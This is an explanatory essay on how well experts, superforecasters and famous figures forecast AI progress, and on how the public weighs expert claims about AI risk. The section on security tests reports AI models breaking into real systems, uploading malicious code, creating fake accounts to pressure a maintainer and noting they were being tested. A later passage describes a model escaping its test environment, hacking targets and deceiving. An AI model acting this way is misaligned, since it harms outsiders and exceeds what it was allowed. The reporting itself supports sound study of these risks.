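Scientists who face a new danger still call for conferences like Asilomar, as MIT News' *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) notes. The Future of Life Institute held its January 2017 AI conference at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles. The biologists' provisional statement applied to federally funded laboratories within a day, but no funder turned the AI principles into rules.

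In 1974 the scientists who asked for a pause were doing the experiments themselves, and they named two narrow types of experiment that any biologist could recognise. Most of the researchers involved depended on public grants. The 2023 AI pause letter was much broader, and the leading AI laboratories had not asked for a pause and were competing for customers.

Biologists could also test their fears one at a time, for example by feeding weakened bacteria to animals. Karnofsky feared that a very capable AI system might pass every test and then find a harmful strategy, which bacteria cannot do. So the fact that fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated is little evidence that fears about AI will too.

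Shockley and the crop laureates are also imperfect comparisons for Hawking and Hinton, who were talking about machines that nobody had built. Shockley was interpreting existing test scores, and the laureates were defending foods that people had eaten for 20 years. The Cambridge board is a better precedent for handling such disagreements. Its members questioned experts on both sides and held that residents should decide whether a risk was acceptable. But they had a narrow question about one kind of laboratory, and could answer it in five months.

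Berg recommended Asilomar as a model only with reservations. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised scientists at public institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. Company scientists already dominate AI research. Berg also doubted that such a conference could settle disputes over ethics or religion.

Berg may have been too pessimistic about companies, since Biogen's executives accepted inspections and health monitoring in exchange for predictable rules. But Cambridge had unusual leverage, because Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and needed the city's permission to build and to use its sewers. A city can refuse permission for a data centre, but it has no comparable power over an AI model that its residents use through the internet.

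## Who has forecast AI best: famous outsiders, AI researchers or trained forecasters?

People who disagree about future AI cannot test their fears in a laboratory, as biologists could with recombinant DNA, but they have been making forecasts for more than a decade, and some of those can now be checked. AI researchers have predicted the speed of AI progress better than trained forecasters, though both groups mostly underestimated it. The famous outsiders seldom said anything precise enough to score.

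### How to score a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It counts an outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If six of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each of the ten a 90% chance scores 0.01 on the six that happened and 0.81 on the four that didn't, for an average of 0.33. A forecaster who gave each a 60% chance scores 0.16 on the six and 0.36 on the four, for an average of 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the overconfident forecaster's 0.33.

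The forecaster who always said 60% was perfectly calibrated but could not tell which six of the ten events would happen. Someone who gave 90% to those six and 10% to the other four would score 0.01.

The early warnings about AI combined claims about how fast it would improve, whether people could control it, and whether it would cause human extinction. Forecasts of speed can be checked within a few years. Evidence about control is arriving bit by bit. A forecast of extinction could never be confirmed, because nobody would be alive to check it.

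### What the famous names predicted

In 2014, Stephen Hawking said that AI "could" end the human race, and Elon Musk tweeted that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Neither statement included a date or probability, so both are compatible with any outcome. That November, in a comment that soon disappeared from the website *Edge*, Musk said he expected a risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. The ten years passed without an AI catastrophe, but he hadn't explained what would count as seriously dangerous.

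Musk later forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades public predictions, marks this as missed, along with Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Hinton knew how well neural networks could read images, but whether hospitals still need radiologists also depends on medicine, which was not his field.

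The only one of the site's five settled forecasts to come true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so this is not a fair sample of anyone's judgment. Some misses were also a matter of timing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic's own model was writing more than 90% of the company's code by September 2026. Other companies may be well behind.

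*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found the same pattern. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. They have a financial interest in exciting forecasts, but they also see unreleased systems. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of AI experts, who expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most.

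The best-known sceptics of the early warnings were not much easier to score. Andrew Ng compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars but gave no date. Yann LeCun doubted Go-playing machines and was proved wrong within two weeks. In 2014 Rodney Brooks thought a malevolent AI was centuries away, a forecast that could be proved wrong early but that nobody alive will see confirmed. He became easier to check on 1 January 2018, when he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, which he has graded every year since.

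Oren Etzioni proposed waiting for warning signs, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, before worrying about AI. Both now exist in limited forms, so anyone who accepted his rule should now be close to worrying. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, although California barred them from freeways in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A pilot in Utah allows an AI to issue new acne prescriptions, with a physician approving every one for the first 100 patients, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

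Part of Etzioni's 2016 survey can also be checked now. None of the 80 respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. When that period ended in March 2026, no system far exceeded the best humans in wisdom and social skills, which were part of the definition Etzioni gave respondents, as quoted by AI Impacts. Only six respondents (7.5%) chose the next period, which runs until March 2041.

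### What AI researchers expected

Researchers who answered the larger 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues also estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks. Slate Star Codex lists some of the average answers, which we can convert to calendar dates by counting from 2016.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat people at poker | 2020 | Programs beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017 and six-player poker in 2019 |
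| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | ChatGPT could do this by about the end of 2022 |
| Do original, high-level mathematical research | About 2065 | AI did this in 2026 |
| Do AI research as well as people | About 2096 | AI does a growing share, but people still direct it |

The researchers' forecasts were close on poker, a few years too late on essays and nearly 40 years too late on mathematics. They may have thought of mathematics as the height of human intelligence and overlooked why it suits machine learning. A computer can check whether a proof is right, so a system can practise without a teacher.

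They did not expect all this to lead to human-level AI soon. In 2016, they gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2026. That didn't happen, as should be the case for nine in ten events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance.

AI researchers were slow to change their forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that the expected date for machines that could do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey. After ChatGPT came out, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but by only a year on average across all 32.

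Even in 2023 researchers were too cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to be capable of most of the 39 tasks on that year's list within ten years, but expected solving a Millennium Prize Problem to be among the last. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, one of which mathematicians had already solved. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

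Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and found every step valid.

Some answers to Grace's surveys depended so much on how the question was asked that they were barely forecasts. In 2023 she and her colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. Someone with a settled view should give much the same answer either way.

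This is partly because expertise in building AI doesn't make researchers good at predicting it. Luke Muehlhauser made the same point in a 2014 article for the World Economic Forum. He cited a retrospective analysis of more than 1,000 technology forecasts, which suggested that statistical models and trend lines tended to do better than expert opinion.

### A tournament for experts and superforecasters

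The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament from June to October 2022 to compare 89 experts on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war, with 80 superforecasters. Participants made predictions, wrote down their reasons, discussed them and could revise their forecasts. The institute paid them for accuracy and for persuading others.

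The median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds despite financial incentives.

That gap may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement includes many people who worry about AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement said that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

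Small probabilities are also hard to state. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and probably less affected by the format, but the institute had not tested this.

The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100, and the experts gave it 94%. Survival would therefore be only slight evidence that the superforecasters' forecast was better, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 (0.99 ÷ 0.94).

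### Who did better on the short questions?

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall but differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI doing as well as it did on three standard tests and at the Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

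| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Over many independent questions about test scores, the probability that well-calibrated forecasters give to a score at least as high as the actual one should average about 50%. Both groups were well below that, the superforecasters more so. But unexpectedly fast improvement in language models would have thrown off all four forecasts at once, so the table is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

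The experts may expect technology in general to move fast. In the same tournament, they forecast that renewable hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000. Optimism about new technology made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so their better AI forecasts don't prove that they understood AI better.

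Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than the simple rules that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The current trend is therefore probably the best place to start when predicting what AI will be able to do next year, followed by the median forecast of a large group, and only then the opinions of individuals such as Musk or Hinton.

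The institute had hoped that accuracy on these short-run questions would show whose views about long-run risk to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were. The most and least worried participants also agreed surprisingly well on 45 questions about the nearer future. If both groups expect the same events over the next few years, those events can't show which group is right about extinction.

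### The expert panel and the prize problem

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP. In August and September 2025 it asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public when AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy think tank staff.

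LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that they gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. AI did it about a year later. If the institute counts the solutions, the 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

In their written reasons, experts who gave high probabilities often cited the head of DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. One sceptical expert cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away" from AI saying anything serious about the problems. The Clay president knew the problems well and had no product to sell, while the head of DeepMind had an obvious commercial interest. But the head of DeepMind knew what AI systems could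 do, and he was much closer to the truth. OpenAI released its solution about 20 months after he spoke.

Some of the low forecasts were more reasonable than they look, because the respondents were partly predicting what a committee would do. Clay waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so several respondents thought an award by 2027 or even 2030 was almost impossible, however good AI became.

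By June 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to affect society more than they had expected a year earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was still 2050.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about two and a half years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. For example, they had expected the best model to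 score 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%.

Other forecasters made the same mistake on that test. The median respondent to a survey by the research group Epoch AI expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that respondents reasoned partly that scores on such tests usually rise quickly once they start to climb. The same respondents predicted only about half the revenue that leading AI companies earned.

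In November 2026 the AI Futures Project found that it had erred in the other direction. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

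They now think a company will probably have AI that can replace its best human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would probably meet Etzioni's definition of superintelligence, and it would arrive in the period that only six of his 80 respondents chose.

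These forecasts are clear enough to score in January 2028, unlike the warnings of 2014. But they depend heavily on an uncertain estimate from METR, which would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. They also want companies to pause, so a reader might suspect that they chose alarming assumptions, but they had previously moved their forecasts to later dates when progress was slower than they expected.

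Their simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for AI that can replace researchers. Several of the methods use the same reports from Anthropic about how much work AI does there, so the dates are less independent than they look.

Other forecasters moved their dates after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano warns AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also covers the many people who remain sceptical. Christiano's warning is unusual because it puts a date on a loss of control, but he described a takeover only as possible, so he would not be proved wrong if 2027 passed without one.

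Neither the AI Futures Project nor the LEAP panel yet has a record good enough to show which better predicts how fast AI will progress, but we should know by the end of 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had moved their dates for AGI earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

### What the security tests showed about control

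Evidence about control came between July and September 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

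The UK AI Security Institute saw something similar in July, while testing Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and its safeguards against hacking disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

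These incidents fit the argument Stuart Russell and Muehlhauser made in 2014 better than they fit Musk's image of a demon. The models had a task, and they harmed or risked harming outsiders to complete it. Brooks may still be right that malevolence is hard to build, but these models didn't need to be malevolent to act this way.

The tests don't show that people would be unable to correct a more capable system. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK institute replayed the scenario, which suggests developers can still change this behaviour. But their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in situations they treat as real.

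### Why speed does not settle the question of extinction

Williams asks whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The proof is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but a forecast of extinction also depends on whether people would lose control of AI and what would happen if they did.

Forecasters who were right about the speed of AI progress have not shown that they can estimate the chance of losing control of AI or of extinction if that happens. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. If it arrives, the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that people will lose control of it, and if they do, a 50% chance that this will lead to extinction. Multiplying the three gives a 5% chance of extinction. If events then convince the reader that superintelligence is certain to arrive by 2050, the result rises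 to 10%, but the other two estimates are still guesses.

The experts on the LEAP panel seem to separate how capable AI will become from how dangerous it will be. They expect much more from AI than they did in 2025, but they think an AI-related catastrophe has only a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute contrasts this with Amodei, who it says gives a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. It has also started to publish risk forecasts from AI models, because the best of them are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters. But that accuracy was measured on questions that have already been settled, so the models' forecasts of catastrophe are untested, as are those of the human forecasters.

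The people who made the fullest case for danger in 2014 were not the ones who expected AI soonest, either. Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom wanted to start work early because they expected making advanced AI safe to take several decades of research and coordination. If they were right, fast progress is bad news because it leaves less time for that work. The reader in the example might then raise their estimate of the chance of losing control from 20% to 40%, and of extinction from 10% to 20%. Whether they should depends on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody can learn from a record of predicting test scores.

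## Which ways of relying on experts bring public belief closer to the evidence?

A forecaster's past record is one of five things that Goldman thinks can help a layperson choose between experts who disagree. The others are the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, how third parties rate the rivals (through degrees and prizes, for example), and whether either has a stake in the answer. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) offers a similar checklist for citizens with a high-school education and web access. Its criteria are whether speakers have the expertise to know, are honest, and respond to criticism from people who know the subject.

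Anderson ranks expertise on a ladder with eight rungs. Laypeople are at the bottom, then people with a science degree or a distant applied profession, then scientists from other fields. The fourth rung is for outside scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician checking another field's statistics. Above them are scientists trained in the field, active researchers, researchers whose findings others build on, and the field's leaders. Anderson gives most of the weight to the top three rungs. A major prize helps someone reach the top only if it is for work in the field. Stephen Hawking's prizes were for physics, so he would be on the third rung for AI, or perhaps the fourth.

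Some of her other tests require no technical knowledge. Suppose a critic of evolution says there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist describes a series of whale ancestors that gradually lost their hind limbs, and the critic repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can still tell that the critic ignored the answer. Goldman likewise thinks a layperson can notice when one expert keeps rebutting the other's evidence and gets no rebuttal in return. But he warns that someone may give quick, smooth answers only because they are a practised debater.

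### Hinton against LeCun

Anderson tried her tests on climate change and found them easy to apply. In 2011 a simple web search led to expert surveys, literature reviews and official reports, all of which agreed. The tests are much less helpful in the dispute between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun over whether AI threatens human survival.

Credentials don't distinguish them, because they shared the Turing Award for the same line of research. Both are on the top rung if the relevant field is machine learning, but they may drop to the fourth if it is the control of systems more capable than people, and researchers disagree about who should then rank above them.

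A layperson can't settle the question from the arguments either. In an online exchange in 2019, Stuart Russell argued that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. LeCun addressed Russell's argument, so he passes Anderson's test, as does Russell. But a layperson would need technical expertise to judge whether the safeguards would work, and the test was supposed to make that expertise unnecessary.

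Judging Hinton and LeCun by their financial interests slightly favours Hinton, because when they disagreed in public in 2023, LeCun worked for Meta and Hinton had just left Google. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of non-profit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But an expert without a financial interest can still be wrong, and the careers of many researchers on Hinton's side depend on the danger being real. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when every expert may be biased, or when nobody outside the field can tell which ones are. He suspects that this is the usual situation.

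AI researchers split about evenly on whether the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is at least 10%, so counting supporters doesn't settle the question. Even if one side had a small majority, Goldman would not want a layperson to rely on it. A smaller group deserves more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get about which experts to trust. In his example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Hinton was wrong about radiologists and LeCun was wrong about Go, but both forecasts were about how soon AI would acquire an ability, and neither man has a track record on whether people can control a superintelligence.

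Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus. That is reasonable advice about whom to believe, but legislators can't wait for a consensus to decide whether to regulate AI. A citizen who hasn't chosen between Hinton and LeCun could still think that a 5% chance of extinction, the median estimate among researchers, justifies some precautions.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, raises a more radical doubt about relying on experts at all, arguing that when they make judgments under uncertainty, they are not significantly more likely than novices to be right and have much the same cognitive biases. This may be true of forecasts about extinction, but it looks too pessimistic about the near future of AI, since experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the results that AI went on to achieve.

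### Telling people what most experts think

Few people will work through a checklist, so communicators often give them its result in a consensus message that states what share of the relevant experts agree on a claim. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested such messages on 1,104 Americans. They told some participants that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans were changing the climate, and asked all participants to estimate the level of agreement before and after. The average estimate began at about 67%. It rose roughly 13 points more among people who saw the message than in the control group, which cut their error from 30 points to about 17. Their own beliefs about the climate moved by only a few points. A repeat of the experiment with 6,301 people produced similar results.

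In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on consensus messages about climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. They measured effects with a statistic called g:

g = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

A single message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agreed by 0.55 standard deviations, but strengthened their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. If we pick one person who saw the message and one who didn't, the first will give the higher estimate of agreement about 65% of the time and have the stronger belief about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

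An experimenter needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. So when Asheley Landrum and colleagues found that consensus messages about genetically modified food did little to change Americans' beliefs, their result was compatible with the small average effect in the combined studies.

Journalists can undo some of the benefit of reporting how many experts agree if they also quote one expert from each side. The psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists on an expert panel agreed and disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those participants were worse at distinguishing claims that nearly all the economists agreed on from claims that divided them, even though everyone had seen the same numbers. Koehler's measure is especially useful because it shows whether people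 can tell strong agreement from weak, whereas most persuasion experiments only show whether a message moved people in the intended direction.

A consensus message about AI risk would be harder to write, because there is no figure like the 97%. A campaigner would probably quote the roughly half of respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers who put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. An AI company would probably quote the two-thirds who think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. Both messages are accurate, but readers would get a much better idea of what researchers think from seeing both, along with the median estimate of 5%, than from seeing only one. Quoting one alarmed and one dismissive researcher is less misleading about AI than about the climate, because AI researchers are divided. It still leaves out the many who consider a catastrophe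 unlikely but far from impossible.

### Who people accept as an expert

Consensus messages rely on audiences agreeing about who the experts are. In an experiment with 1,500 US adults, the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues described fictional scientists with impressive credentials. They randomly varied each scientist's conclusions, kept his credentials the same, and asked participants whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When the scientist described climate change as an established risk, people with individualistic and hierarchical values were more than 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to accept him as an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarians were the less accepting group, by more than 50 points.

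Scientists judge their colleagues partly by whether they share their colleagues' views. Goldman describes this as using one's own opinions to calibrate someone else's authority. This makes sense when a person has good independent grounds for those opinions, but a layperson who does it is only using the expert to confirm a view they already hold. For example, a person who thinks the danger from AI is science fiction may respond to Hinton's warning by thinking less of Hinton.

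Speakers can sometimes overcome this problem when they say something unexpected from someone in their position. The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs corrected misinformation about climate change and attributed each correction to a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist. Corrections from Republicans worked best, especially among Republican participants.

People who have changed their minds can also be persuasive. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues showed about 650 US adults a video of Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who once destroyed genetically modified crops and later defended them. Some participants saw him explain only the benefits of the crops, while others also heard how he had changed his mind. Those who heard about his conversion were more persuaded. They thought his arguments were stronger but didn't find him more credible, so apparently they weren't persuaded because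 they were impressed by what he had given up.

Hinton is the best-known convert on AI risk. A careful reader could take his giving up his job at Google as evidence that he is sincere, but the experiment with Lynas suggests that most audiences would respond more to hearing why he changed his mind. Nobody has run the same experiment with a video of Hinton.

### Changing belief and losing trust

Scientists don't automatically lose credibility when they take a public position, but they may lose it for supporting some policies. In a 2017 study of 1,235 US adults, John Kotcher and colleagues showed each participant a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to urging people to act and recommending specific policies. Only a call to build more nuclear power stations clearly reduced the scientist's credibility. A call to limit emissions from coal power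 stations did not. These results may not apply to AI researchers who supported a pause, because they have campaigned for years, while each participant saw a single post by a scientist they didn't know.

The journal *Nature* was hurt much more when its editors used their scientific reputation to endorse Joe Biden in the 2020 US presidential election. The following year, Floyd Zhang told some of 4,260 US adults about the endorsement and gave the others an article about the journal's new design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were 38% less likely to request its articles about COVID-19. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

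This loss matters because an audience may reject a scientist's later findings too. According to *Public perception of scientists*, politically conservative Americans view scientific research positively but the scientific community negatively. Such people might accept a finding about AI but reject the researchers who announce it.

In a national panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, respondents rated AI scientists below climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*). But their politics and the media they followed predicted their view of AI scientists much less well than their view of climate scientists. A party leader who took up AI risk as a cause could make views of AI scientists more partisan, as Al Gore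 may have done with global warming.

### What experiments on AI have found

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, tested the effect of some of the famous warnings. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read or watched one media item, such as a CNN video about Hawking, a video of Elon Musk or one by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Before and after, participants listed events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants ranked AI higher afterwards or added it to their list for the first time, with a range of 26% to 64% across the items.

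There was no control group, so some of the rise may have come from people guessing what the researchers wanted to hear after watching a video about AI. The items did seem to differ in effect, since their results spread over 38 percentage points, while chance alone would typically spread ten results from groups of 50 people over about 20. But the items also differed in length, format and content, so the surveys can't show that fame made the difference.

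One reader of Otto's summary thought the CNN video had worked especially well because of Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had not worked especially well, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. Barrat was far less famous than Hawking, but he spoke well and had several minutes to explain his views.

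A messenger effect is a change in belief caused by who delivers a message. To isolate it, an experimenter has to keep the content the same. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 people in the United States to read about AI's environmental benefits, its environmental harms, or nothing. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and those who had read nothing gave it 8.5 on average. The table shows how far each text moved that rating.

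| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Costs of AI | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the message changed opinions a great deal but that who delivered it hardly mattered. Only one of the many outcomes they measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, depended on the speaker. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so people in both groups could reasonably think they were relying on scientists. A famous physicist, a pope and an anonymous AI researcher would differ from one another much more than these two speakers did. The study was also about energy use, on which people may hold weaker views than they do on extinction.

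The same experiment shows why a persuasive message need not make people better informed. The two texts moved people in opposite directions from roughly the same starting point, so at least one group must on average have moved away from the truth, wherever it lies on that scale. Both groups had read claims that resemble real news coverage.

More recent evidence comes from focus groups that the polling firm Engagious held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script in favour of safety rules. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the reason given in the July script for worrying about catastrophe was that Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm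 replaced the three names with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Participants who would have dismissed the danger as conjecture now took it seriously, and many were horrified.

This suggests that a real incident persuades more people than a famous name, and it gives them something they can check. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other passages between the rounds; the August script, for example, admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm wanted a script that would win support for regulation, so it had no reason to check whether listeners ended up with an accurate idea of the incident or of how likely a catastrophe is. In July, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

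*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, have trouble imagining exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. These reactions can keep people from acting on a message whether or not it is true. Campaigners who choose whichever message mobilises best might therefore end up talking about jobs and children even if extinction were the greater danger.

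### How far the public is from the experts

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, compared the views of US adults and AI experts in the summer and autumn of 2024.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
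| Expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 24% | 76% |
| Highly worried about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly worried about losing human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly worried about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly worried about bias | 55% | 55% |

The public can disagree with AI experts without being wrong. Three-quarters of the experts expect AI to benefit them, and they may be right, since they are paid to work on it. A translator may be just as right to expect harm. Labour economists are also better placed than AI researchers to predict job losses. On other questions, anyone can check which group was closer. For example, 51% of the experts and 19% of the public thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers do, and those views can be compared with crash records.

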